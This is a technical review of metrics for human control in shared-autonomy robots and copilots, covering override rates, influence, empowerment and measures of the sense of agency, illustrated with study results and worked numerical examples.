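In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 17 able-bodied novices tidied a table with a robot arm. They told the robot what to do by voice, a vision-language-action model moved the arm, and they could correct it with a joystick. They were active for 56.5% of the time (41.7% using the joystick and 14.8% speaking). Song and colleagues say that this halves the active control time compared with using the joystick alone. But the task also took slightly longer with assistance, 324.5 seconds instead of 305.9, so people were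 active for about 183 seconds. If they pushed the joystick for the whole of the unassisted trial, assistance cut their active time by 40%. If they pushed it only 61% of the time, like the wheelchair drivers, they were active for about 187 seconds without assistance, and the saving nearly disappears. Participants reported significantly less mental and physical effort with assistance, so it probably made the work easier, even though it cut their active time by less than half.

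It makes sense to treat human control as a cost when the person has no reason to care who steers. That is roughly the case for Ma and colleagues' delivery robots, whose remote operators are at work and have other things to do. On 16 real sidewalk routes totalling 2.8 km, people operated the robot for 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.7% to 16.9% for three other systems. (Ma and colleagues also report 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres. At one metre per second, 1.73% of the time would leave a tenth of a second for each, so the two figures probably don't count the same events.)

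Both readings are reasonable for someone in the wheelchair. Fifteen of Xu and colleagues' participants liked the shared mode best, six preferred manual control, and nobody chose the fully autonomous mode, even though it needed no joystick input. This is some evidence against treating input purely as a burden. However, the autonomous mode hit obstacles 158 times, compared with 27 for manual and 18 for shared, so people had good reason to want a joystick. Everyone also used the modes in the same order, with shared mode last, which may have helped it.

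A case study in *SAPS* gives clearer evidence, though from only one person. A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, very experienced with robot arms, used the system at home. On the real arm he was 15.5% faster with the shared methods than with teleoperation and succeeded equally often. Yet he ranked teleoperation first and rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared methods. He found every shared method more work than teleoperation, although measuring time under human control would suggest they were less. He had no training with the shared methods and didn't know which one he was using, so practice might have changed his mind. None of the 13 able-bodied participants ranked teleoperation first on the real arm.

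### Why the person stepped in

Knowing why each intervention happened would help considerably in distinguishing those that exercise control from those that are a burden. Someone who pushes the stick because they have chosen the bottle instead of the mug is using their control, while someone who pushes it to stop the arm from knocking over the mug is doing work that a better machine would have saved them.

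A third reason people take control is that the system prompts them to. Song and colleagues' system does this when its policy tends to fail, mostly during grasps and releases. A detector uses images from a wrist camera to estimate how likely it is that the arm is about to interact with an object. If the estimate is high enough and the policy is also about to open or close the gripper, the system holds back the gripper command and hands control to the person, alerting them with an on-screen message and a vibration in the joystick. The policy resumes once the person has finished. People can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick. One person had to pull the arm back from a drawer it had just opened because the policy kept it there instead of going to fetch a grape.

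These requests put the person in charge at the moments that matter most, which is a reason to count them as control. But the machine decides when they happen, and people may feel summoned. Participants rated the assistance as quicker and easier than the joystick alone and were more willing to use it again, but they gave it lower scores for "Wanted" and "Trust". They also completed slightly less of the task with it (91.3% against 96.3%), partly because the policy sometimes misinterpreted instructions and they had to override it. A report could list requested interventions, corrections of mistakes and changes of plan separately. The recordings would usually be enough to identify the requested interventions, but distinguishing a correction from a change of plan probably requires asking the person.

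The length of an intervention is also a poor measure of how much the person decides. "Put the grape in the drawer" takes a couple of seconds to say and determines what the arm does for the next minute. Ma and colleagues' operators can type an instruction, draw an arrow or sketch a route on the video. In the test with recorded trips, assuming two-second takeovers, these options cut human operation from 22% of the time to between 8% and 13%, although an operator who sketches a route still chooses where the robot goes.

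### One override that matters, or a hundred that don't

Suppose a reach lasts 500 updates, with one command from the person at each. One assistant changes 100 of the commands, each time nudging the hand slightly towards the mug the person is steering for, so its override rate is 20%. Another changes only one command, a rate of 0.2%, but that change closes the gripper on the bottle. Measured by override rate, the second assistant leaves the person far more control, although it is the one that gave them the wrong object.

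When an assistant rarely overrides the user, the overrides that remain can be the important ones. Tan and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where a simulated player gains 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 10 for walking into pools of water on the way. With a high penalty on overrides, the copilot steps in only when the player is about to walk into the water. With a lower penalty, it also corrects the route to the goal. As the penalty falls, the copilot overrides more often, but the added overrides matter less and less. In Lunar Lander, the copilot also intervenes more when the lander is falling fast or tilting steeply, and rarely at the start.

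A player who doesn't want to get wet would welcome all of those few overrides. Overrides become a problem when the copilot's reward leaves out something the user cares about. If the mug and the bottle earn equal reward, switching between them hardly changes the copilot's expected reward, but it determines whether the user gets the one they want. Weighting each override by the change in expected reward would therefore give almost no weight to that switch. It would be better to weight each override by whether it changed the outcome, but researchers would then have to work out what would have happened without it.

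A count of overrides also doesn't measure how they feel to the user. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a driving-simulator study with 83 participants. It compares a safety filter that intervenes only at the last moment, ignoring the driver's input, with one that intervenes more smoothly and takes that input into account. The hypothesis was that drivers would keep more agency with the smoother filter. The last-moment filter could easily have the lower override count, though, since it acts only when it has to.

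On the real arm, *SAPS* stops the policy from reversing a person's command to open or close the gripper for five seconds after they give it. Pressing the button takes a fraction of a second, so it hardly affects the share of time that the person is active, but it can decide whether they drop the cup.

### How large a change counts

Tan and colleagues' definition works for buttons. With a joystick, nearly every command changes a little, so researchers need a threshold, and the threshold can determine the result. Take a ten-second reach in which the executed action is 1 cm per second away from the command for 8 seconds, 4 for 1.5 seconds, and 12 for half a second:

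| A change counts as an override if it exceeds | Override rate |
|---|---|
| 0 cm/s | 100% |
| 2 cm/s | 20% |
| 5 cm/s | 5% |
| 15 cm/s | 0% |

The same recording can give different override rates, depending on how much the assistant must change a command before the change counts as an override. One way to choose this threshold is to find the smallest change that people notice, by altering their commands by different amounts in practice trials and asking whether the robot arm did what they told it to. Another is to measure how far the arm strays from commands during teleoperation without assistance, because of delays and motor limits, and count only changes that are clearly larger. Reporting the rate at several thresholds is easier and lets readers choose.

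A threshold can also inflate the count. If the change hovers around the threshold of 5 cm per second and crosses it twelve times in a second, the software may record six overrides where the person noticed one. Most of these extra overrides can be avoided by counting an override as finished only when the change falls below a lower threshold, such as 3 cm per second.

Counting user interventions also requires a threshold. In *SAPS*, any input larger than 0.001 counts as the person being active. If a worn gamepad stick rested just above that value and nothing else filtered out the input, the software would record the person as active even after they had put the gamepad down. Under takeover, the arm would also stay nearly still until the person gave a larger input.

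### Does silence mean consent?

Collier and colleagues' robot arm stops when the person lets go of the joystick, but the arms in *SAPS* and *Assistron* keep moving, as does the wheelchair in its shared mode. Anyone counting overrides on these devices has to decide whether to include movement without a command.

The answer greatly changes the results. The table uses the active times that *SAPS* reports for the real arm. It assumes that the policy always moves the arm when the person gives no command, and never proposes exactly what the person commands.

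| Method | Override rate if silence is consent | Override rate if silence means "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0% | 56% |
| Equal blending | 45% | 100% |

Tan and colleagues treat no input as a command to do nothing. One of their simulated Lunar Lander pilots never fires an engine, so it would count as overridden whenever the copilot fires one, which is much of the flight. A real person who never touched the controls, though, might just be happy to let the copilot land. Reddy and colleagues' "do nothing" key avoids this problem.

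Silence is better evidence of consent if the person chose the goal. Someone who picks a destination for the wheelchair and then sits back has presumably agreed to go there, though perhaps not to a route that passes so close to the whiteboards. Silence is weaker evidence when objecting is hard. Under takeover in *SAPS*, people can't stop the arm by letting go, because letting go gives the policy control. To make the arm wait while they think, they have to keep giving it tiny commands. Evaluators should report what happens when the person lets go and how the person can stop the device.

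If the recordings show that people often correct the arm within a second of letting go, they probably hadn't approved of what it was about to do. A stop button would give more direct evidence, since pressing it is an unambiguous objection.

### People who have stopped correcting

People can also be silent because they have given up. Suppose the machine heads for the wrong object 20 times in someone's first session, and they correct it 16 times. By the fifth session it still makes 20 mistakes, but they correct only 4, because pushing against it is tiring and often doesn't work. This 75% drop in interventions would count as a large improvement in a paper that treats human control as a burden, and as a drop in disagreements in one that treats silence as consent.

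The share of mistakes that the person corrected fell from 80% to 20%. To calculate this share, researchers need to know when the machine was wrong, so people have to say beforehand what they want. Researchers could also make the arm head for the wrong object in a few trials, at a safe speed, and record how often and how quickly people step in. If people still correct nearly all of these planted mistakes in the last session, they are probably satisfied with what the arm is doing when they don't step in.

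People can also intervene more because the system responds badly. Some wheelchair users noticed a delay between moving the joystick and the chair's response. One told Xu and colleagues, "I ended up pushing the joystick more just to correct the direction", and others said the delay made them overcorrect. These corrections raise the control percentage without giving users more control.

Tan and colleagues' simulated pilots neither give up nor push harder when the copilot overrides them, so tests with them miss both problems.

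## Whether the user's input changes the outcome

An assistant that ignores the user can still score perfectly on agreement and overrides. Suppose a robot arm always fetches the mug, even if the user uses the joystick to steer toward the bottle. When a user steers straight for the mug, the hand moves where they push, so the disagreement angle is 0° and the override rate is 0%.

Another arm infers which object the person is pushing towards and plans its own route there. When someone with a tremor pushes roughly towards the bottle, the arm rises over the bowl, swings round it and comes down on the bottle from behind, often moving 60° or more away from the direction of the stick. It executes none of the commands unchanged, so the override rate is 100%. But the person still gets whichever object they push towards, whether that is the bottle or the mug.

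The person has different amounts of influence over these arms, where influence means how much the outcome would have changed if their input had been different. They have no influence over the arm that always fetches the mug, and complete influence over which object the other arm fetches. Agreement and override counts can't show this difference because they only compare the commands the person gave with what the arm did next. Influence depends on what would have happened if the person had given other commands.

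### Influence over the motion and over the goal

A user whose robotic arm plans its own route can influence the goal but has almost no control over the motion. Once the arm has identified a bottle as the goal, small changes in how the user pushes the stick don't change the path. This hardly matters if they just want a drink, but it matters a lot if they are painting or trying to keep the arm's elbow away from someone sitting beside them.

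People can also influence the motion but not which goal they reach. A beginner flying Lunar Lander without help controls every thruster burst, but if they crash within seconds wherever they try to land, their choice of landing site makes no difference.

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) proposes a way to score an interface without knowing what its users are trying to do. The score is the mutual information between the user's command and the change in the state of the game or robot that followed, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The researchers tested it on 540,000 time steps from earlier studies, including data from players who flew a lander with the copilot that Reddy and colleagues built in 2018. In that copilot's data, higher scores went with worse results. The copilot prevents crashes by ignoring many commands, which reduces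 the player's influence over the next moment. When the researchers compared each command with the end of the episode instead, the correlation became positive, because a lander that hasn't crashed can still go where the player wants.

They chose the longer interval after seeing the negative result, so this is more an after-the-fact explanation than a test. Their score also rises when users' commands are easier to predict from the situation, which they take as a sign that the interface is intuitive, so it isn't purely a measure of influence. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that anyone measuring influence has to decide how far ahead to look. They say their method's main limitation is that someone has to know whether the user wants to control what happens next or what happens by the end.

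### Measuring influence by varying the input

Here is an example with invented numbers. An assistant helps a person steer a robot arm toward one of two objects. It guesses that the person wants the mug, perhaps because they usually do. The arm fetches the object they steer for in 9 of 10 trials when the guess is right, and in 3 of 10 when it is wrong. In every failed trial, it fetches the other object.

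| The person steers for | Gets the mug | Gets the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| The mug | 90% | 10% |
| The bottle | 70% | 30% |

Steering for the bottle instead of the mug raises the chance of getting the bottle from 10% to 30%. The person's influence over the goal is therefore 20 percentage points, on a scale where 0 means that the input makes no difference and 100 means that it decides everything. With more than two possible outcomes, the same calculation is:

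influence = ½ × sum over outcomes of |P(outcome | one input) − P(outcome | another input)|

This is hard to see from the overall success rate. If the person wants the mug in 80% of trials, they get what they want in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of trials, which makes the assistant look decent.

The influence also depends on what the arm does when it fails. If it had come back empty in every failed trial, steering for the bottle would have stopped it from ever bringing the mug, and the influence would be 90 points, even though the person would get the bottle no more often. Researchers who record only success and failure can't tell these two cases apart.

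To fill in such a table, researchers have to compare different inputs, and they can do this in several ways.

**Running the assistant alone.** Reddy and colleagues ran their 2018 copilot without a pilot and compared its landings with the team's. The comparison requires an assistant that moves without input, so it wouldn't work on Collier and colleagues' arm. It also requires goals the assistant can't guess from the person's habits. If the assistant in the example always fetched the mug when left alone, it would succeed in 80% of trials, against 78% for the team, and the person's input would seem slightly harmful. If the researchers assigned the mug and the bottle equally often, the assistant alone would drop to 50% and the team to 60%.

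**Changing goals midway.** While a person is steering the robot toward a mug, a signal that the robot can't detect tells them to get a bottle instead. Researchers record how often people succeed in switching, and vary the timing of the signal to find out when it becomes too late. They also need to run the same trials with direct teleoperation, because nobody can switch once the gripper is closing, even without assistance. If the signal came one second before the grasp, and people switched successfully in 80% of trials with direct teleoperation but 20% with assistance, the assistance would have removed most of their control at that point. The drawback is that people who expect a signal may steer more hesitantly than they would at home.

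**Asking for a goal the system was not given.** Researchers leave an object, such as the salt, off the system's list or out of its training data, then ask the person to fetch it. The arm must be physically able to pick it up, and researchers again need direct teleoperation trials to show whether the person could have fetched it unaided. This is the hardest of these tests for a system that chooses from a list, but it is realistic because people at home will want things the designer didn't think of.

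Researchers can replay a recorded trial by returning the robot or simulator to its starting state and feeding it different commands, either random ones or ones recorded while the person was pursuing a different goal. They need the assistant's software, a recording of every command, and a way to reproduce the original conditions, including any random disturbances. The main advantage is that participants don't have to do more trials.

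### Why replay can fail

Replay gives the wrong answer when the person would have reacted differently. Suppose someone is steering a robot hand toward a mug, and the researchers replace one second of their input with a push to the right. The hand is now 10 cm to the right of its original position, but the recording continues with the commands the person gave from the old position. These take the hand past the mug, which makes that one second of input appear to have decided the outcome, even though a real person would have seen the hand drift and steered back.

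Replay can also underestimate the user's influence. Suppose the assistant responds to a single push towards the bottle by pulling the hand back towards the mug. The recorded commands that follow don't oppose this pull, but someone who wanted the bottle would have pushed again, and probably harder.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative action. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others and on chance. With such a model, researchers can change one command, keep the chance events the same, and recalculate everything that follows, including the person's later commands. Recalculating those commands requires an equation for how the person reacts, which a recording doesn't contain.

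Replay is therefore most reliable for the first fraction of a second, before anyone could have reacted, and in that time it measures influence over the motion. It also works with simulated pilots, because researchers can calculate how the pilots would react. For measuring a real person's influence over the goal, having them change goals works better, because the test then includes their reactions.

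### Empowerment

The most developed formal measure of influence is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment puts a number on those options without reference to any particular task. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state that results:

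empowerment = maximum of [H(later state) − H(later state | actions)]

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person could mix their available actions, including actions they never choose in practice.

Suppose a device has one button for the mug and one for the bottle. If each button always brings its own object and the person presses both equally often, an observer who can't see which button is pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about which object will arrive. Seeing the press removes that uncertainty, so the empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons bring the mug, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the empowerment is 0.

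If the buttons have the percentages in the table above and the person presses them equally often, the mug arrives 80% of the time, so the outcome has 0.722 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button was pressed reduces this to an average of (0.469 + 0.881) ÷ 2 = 0.675 bits. The difference is 0.047 bits, and no other mix of presses gives noticeably more. So this person has about a twentieth of the empowerment they would have with a reliable device.

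### A copilot trained to increase empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants that never infer the person's goal. The assistant receives a bonus for keeping the person's options open:

reward = ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

They first tried this in a simulated grid, where a simulated person is trapped by blocks that only the assistant can move. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. Someone boxed into a corner can only stay where they are, so over one step they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If the assistant moves one block away, they can stay or step out, which gives them 1 bit. With both blocks gone, they have three options, or about 1.58 bits.

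In one set of 100 trials, blocks surrounded the person on all four sides. An assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two always succeeded when the real goal was on the list, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't. Sometimes it put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence of what they wanted. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had the right goal on its list.

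Du and colleagues then turned to Lunar Lander, where calculating empowerment was too slow for training with people. As a rough proxy, they simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. The copilot couldn't see the landing site and had only the pilot's last 20 actions to go on. The table shows how often simulated pilots landed successfully with the best copilot of each kind.

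| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no input | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Comparing the other pilots with the one that gives no input is a rough test of whether their commands affect landing. With the bonus, the laggy and noisy pilots landed at least three times as often as the no-input pilot, so their commands probably contributed a lot. The sensor pilot landed barely more often than the no-input pilot, so most of its success may have come from the copilot alone.

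In the human study, 20 people each flew 25 practice episodes and then 50 episodes with each kind of copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control over the lander when the copilot had the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), and thought it overrode useful commands less often (4.5 against 5.35). Neither difference in ratings was significant after correcting for the number of questions.

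The pilots' comments are more informative about control. They said the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could use the steadier flight to reach the site. They apparently gave up some influence over the motion and gained some over where they landed. The study can't confirm this, because it measured success and opinions and did not vary the pilots' input.

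### Control people have and control they use

When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, but the pilot doesn't get to choose where. The proxy couldn't detect this problem because the pilot and copilot fly the same lander, and the random flights show where the lander could go, not whose commands would take it there.

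Salge and colleagues describe empowerment in general as the ability to change the future, whether or not anyone is changing it. This is partly a strength for an assistive arm, since someone who fetches the mug every day still benefits from being able to get the bottle. But the calculation also fully counts options that are too difficult for the person to use, such as a sequence of twenty perfectly timed pushes.

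*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) responds to this with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the states that follow. This leaves out action sequences no one would perform, but habit lowers the score just as lack of control does. If someone choosing between two objects picks the mug 95% of the time and the arm always follows their input, their effective empowerment over the choice is only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who picks each object equally often.

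A comparison with a reference assistant helps with this. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much effective empowerment someone loses when a trained assistant replaces a reference one, such as one that acts at random. For a robot arm, the natural reference would be direct teleoperation. The person who nearly always wants the mug would also have 0.29 bits under teleoperation, so the obedient arm would not reduce their effective empowerment.

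Their own concern was bystanders. They trained assistants to raise one simulated person's empowerment in grids that a second simulated person also used. Depending on the conditions, the second person lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, for example because a box ended up in their way. They also point out that a state can remain reachable even when the person's actions no longer decide whether it comes about. If an arm fetched the mug or the bottle at random, for instance, either object could still arrive, but the person would have no say in which.

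A different measure of the control people use comes from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything on the machine's side is known, and divide it by the total uncertainty:

human share = H(outcome | machine's variables) ÷ H(outcome)

Their main example is an autonomous weapon whose operator always makes the final decision. They conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions in the system, so keeping a person "in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the person has much influence. This warning is useful because an operator who nearly always follows the machine's recommendation has little effect on the outcome.

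For shared autonomy, though, the formula can be badly wrong. When a robot arm infers which object the person wants and fetches it, the inferred object is one of the machine's variables. Knowing that variable leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the formula gives a human share of 0, even though the person's choice determined the outcome. The model also assumes no noise inside the system, so a gripper that sometimes drops things at random would violate that assumption and increase the human share.

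Effective empowerment can instead overstate a person's control, because it is calculated from recordings of what people did. Suppose the experimenter tells the machine before each trial which of two objects is the goal. When the goal is the mug, the person pushes towards the mug, but the arm would bring it whatever the person did. Commands and outcomes match perfectly, which looks like 1 bit of control, even though the person has no influence. Researchers can avoid this by assigning goals at random and keeping them from the machine.

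### Options nobody wants

Empowerment also counts options that the person doesn't care about. An arm hovering over a drawer of fifty teaspoons could score higher than one within reach of the only mug, even when the person wants the mug. People also sometimes want things that reduce their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from having the child.

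The same paper offers a partial answer, a proof that links effective empowerment to how well people do. If the assistant looks far enough ahead:

average reward ≥ (e ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person picks actions that serve their aims. So raising effective empowerment raises the minimum average reward the person can expect. But the proof assumes that people's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all the states, so that no state is more likely to matter to them than any other. This assumption is false if people are more likely to want the mug than the fiftieth teaspoon.

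Another answer is to count only differences that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor", a matrix that selects the parts of the future state that someone wants to control. For the arm, this could be which object is in the gripper, or the position of the hand but not the angle of the elbow. This approach seems right for evaluation, because researchers already have to decide whether they care about the motion or the goal. But it loses some of empowerment's original appeal, because somebody has to know what the person cares about.

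### How hard it is to estimate

Even with Lunar Lander's six actions, there are about 3.7 million billion different sequences of 20 actions. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as needing too much computation to use on a robot while it is running. Proxies that need less computation can also fail. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compared one such proxy, from Du and colleagues, with a newer method that learns to estimate effective empowerment with neural networks. The proxy matched the newer method in a grid with two blocks, but in harder grids it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game *Overcooked*, it scored 5, compared with 69 for random actions and 91 for the newer method. All of these tests used simulated people.

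Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, still describe mutual information as difficult to compute in complex settings or over long periods. For their coding assistant, they instead use a language model's estimate of how predictable the next stretch of code is. The assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to another assistant 78% of the time. That is good evidence that people liked it, but it doesn't show how much the finished program would have changed if they had typed something else.

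Evaluating an arm with two objects on a table is much easier than training an assistant, because researchers can count how often each command brings each object. But with only ten trials per command, an arm that ignored the person completely would show roughly 0.04 bits of influence by chance, nearly as much as the 0.047 bits in the example. Researchers would need about 60 trials per command to have an 80% chance of detecting the example's 20-point influence at the 5% significance level.

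## The sense of agency and how it is measured

The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling their actions and, through them, events in the world. If a man steers a robot arm to a mug and feels that he fetched it, he has a sense of agency over the mug's arrival, even if the arm would have fetched it without him. A person can also have complete influence over the arm without feeling that they control it.

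The sense of agency also differs from satisfaction and trust. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, people felt more in control with direct teleoperation than with all-goals assistance but didn't like it significantly more. Trust is an expectation that the machine will do the right thing, and most people can trust a taxi driver without feeling that they are steering.

Ownership of a limb is also distinct from the sense of agency. Shibuya, Unenaka and Ohki (2018), in *The Relationship Between the Virtual Hand Illusion and Motor Performance*, define ownership as the feeling that one's body belongs to oneself. If a nurse lifts your arm, you still feel that the arm is yours, but not that you lifted it. With a robot arm, people can usually feel that they are moving it without feeling that it is part of their body.

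### Where the feeling comes from

The main explanation of the sense of agency has long been the comparator model. When someone decides to move, the brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the person will see and feel as a result. It then compares this prediction with the actual sensations. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event, and the feeling weakens as the mismatch grows. Sato and Yasuda, in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, found that such mismatches reduced the sense of agency but not the sense of ownership.

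For a robot arm, the mismatch resembles the disagreement angle, but the mismatch can shrink while the angle stays the same. Suppose an assistant always pulls the hand 20° to the left of the user's command. After an hour of practice, the user may have learned to expect the pull. Their prediction would then match what they see, and on this model they should feel in control again.

Comparing predicted with observed movement can't fully explain the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which people stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward, so that the helper's arms appeared where their own would be. When people heard an instruction before each movement, they reported some control over the helper's arms, even though they had sent no command to their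 own muscles. Without that command, the brain had no prediction of the usual kind to compare with what they saw.

Synofzik and colleagues distinguished two levels of the sense of agency. The *feeling* of agency is the unreflective sense of doing something, which people mostly notice when it is missing. The *judgement* of agency is the belief people form when they think about who caused what. It can draw on anything they know, including whether they succeeded and whether a machine was helping.

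Success affects the sense of agency because people infer control from it. They reason that the dot would have reached the square if they had been in control, and it did, so they probably were. This inference is reasonable when failure is likely without control. It is unreliable with a capable assistant, because a robot arm might get the mug 95% of the time whatever the person does.

### Asking people how much control they felt

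The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask one question after a trial or block of trials, such as how much the person agrees with "I felt in control". Javdani et al. and Collier et al. both collected ratings of felt control. A single question takes a few seconds, works with any device and doesn't interrupt the task. Its main limitation is that each answer covers everything since the previous one, so it can't show when someone stopped feeling in control.

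The wording of the question matters. Some researchers ask how much control the person had over an object, and others ask how far the person caused an event. Someone who presses a button that sends a robot to fetch a mug has clearly caused the mug to arrive, but may have had no control over how the robot fetched it.

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, also warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. For example, a participant who tries four obviously different levels of assistance may spread their ratings across the scale because they think the researcher wants that.

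Short scales ask several related questions and average the answers, so one misread question affects the score less. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) used four statements about a cursor that people moved by hand. People rated whether the cursor moved as they wanted, whether they felt they were controlling it, whether they felt they were causing its movement, and whether they expected it to move the same way as their hand. All four statements were worded positively, and Endo and colleagues note that people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised the scores.

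Averaging the answers can also hide a useful difference between them. If an assistive arm filters out a person's tremor, they might strongly agree that it moved as they wanted but disagree that they expected it to move as their hand did. Reporting each answer separately would show the difference.

The Sense of Agency Scale is a longer questionnaire about how much control people feel they have over their mind, body and surroundings in general. Researchers could use it to check whether that feeling changed after someone lived with a robot arm for six months, or whether two groups of participants differed from the start. But its questions aren't about a particular device, so it is unsuitable for comparing two assistants in one afternoon.

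### Measuring intentional binding

All these questionnaires mostly capture judgements. To get at the feeling without asking about it, researchers use intentional binding, the tendency to judge the interval between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. The review by Wen and colleagues describes the original procedure. A person watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and reports where it was when something happened. They do this in four kinds of trial. The errors in this example are invented:

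| What happens | What the person reports | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| They press a key when they like, and nothing follows | Time of the press | 10 ms too early |
| A tone sounds without a press | Time of the tone | 15 ms too late |
| They press, and a tone sounds 250 ms later | Time of the press | 5 ms too late |
| They press, and a tone sounds 250 ms later | Time of the tone | 30 ms too early |

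When the press causes the tone, the person judges the press to be 15 ms later than when they press without a tone, and the tone to be 45 ms earlier than when it sounds by itself, so the two seem 60 ms closer together. Based on the errors in the first two rows, a 250 ms interval would have seemed like 275 ms, but it seems like 215 ms when the press causes the tone.

In a shorter method, people directly estimate the interval between the key press and the tone. For example, a person might hear the tone 500 ms after pressing the key and estimate the interval at 430 ms. Researchers compare these estimates with those from another condition, such as when a machine pushes the person's finger down. The method can't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the tone shifted, but people don't have to watch a clock, so it suits tasks that require them to look elsewhere.

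Either way, researchers need a distinct action, a distinct effect and a delay between them. For the arm at the table, they could sound a tone half a second after the person closes the gripper. This would measure the feeling of agency only at that moment, not during the ten seconds of steering before it. The judgements are also noisy, so people have to repeat the task many times. Delaying the arm's own movement would give researchers an interval to ask about, but would make the arm harder to use.

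Other indirect measures have different limits. People perceive a touch or sound they produce themselves as weaker than the same one from outside, but this effect fades with delay, so it is an unsuitable measure for delays over 200 ms. Researchers can record brain activity without interrupting anyone, though the signals linked to agency also change for other reasons. In their review, Wen and colleagues suggest a test that would suit a robot arm better, in which the arm drifts slightly off course and researchers see whether the person corrects it. Someone who no longer feels in control may not bother, but someone who didn't notice the drift won't correct it either.

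### When automation takes over the decisions

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked 13 people to supervise a simulated aircraft. Avoiding another aircraft on its path meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. At the lowest level of automation, the person did all three. At the next level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also set the wheel, and at the highest it also pressed the button while the person watched.

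A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the button press (or after a light and a sound, when the computer acted alone). People estimated this interval after every trial. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

With each increase in automation, people judged the intervals to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause (p < 0.01 for every step). The loss of binding was clear at the two longer delays but not at 750 ms. At the middle levels, people pressed the same button as at the lowest level, but they apparently felt less agency over the press when a computer had chosen the heading.

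Berberian and colleagues also found that each person's interval estimates and ratings correlated strongly across the four levels (average r = −0.84), and took this as support for binding as a measure of agency. This support is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four levels, even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, people may have judged intervals differently only because they were less busy just before them.

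The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports a similar loss in a study by Coyle and colleagues, where a computer helped people move a mouse pointer to a target. People showed binding with mild help but not with medium or high levels of help.

### When help improves the steering

Other experiments have found that help can make people feel *more* in control. In Wen and colleagues' 2015 experiment, 17 students used two keys to turn a moving dot towards a square. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 ms after each press. The computer carried out every command in half of the trials. In the other half, it ignored commands that would turn the dot away from the square, as long as the dot was already heading roughly the right way. Nobody told the students about this help.

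At delays of 400 and 700 ms, the students reached the square faster with help and rated the dot as more under their control, although some of their commands had no effect on it. At 100 ms the help didn't significantly change their speed or their ratings, so they felt more in control only when they also performed better. Inoue and colleagues (2017) found the same benefit in people who knew about the assistance, so the benefit doesn't depend on hiding the help.

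*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) varied the amount of help more finely. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar, and the computer reduced their error by a set percentage. If someone was 100 pixels off, they saw the cursor 67 pixels off at 33% automation, 34 pixels off at 66%, and on the centre at 100%. This is the linear blend from earlier in the report, with an assistance weight of 0.33, 0.66 or 1.

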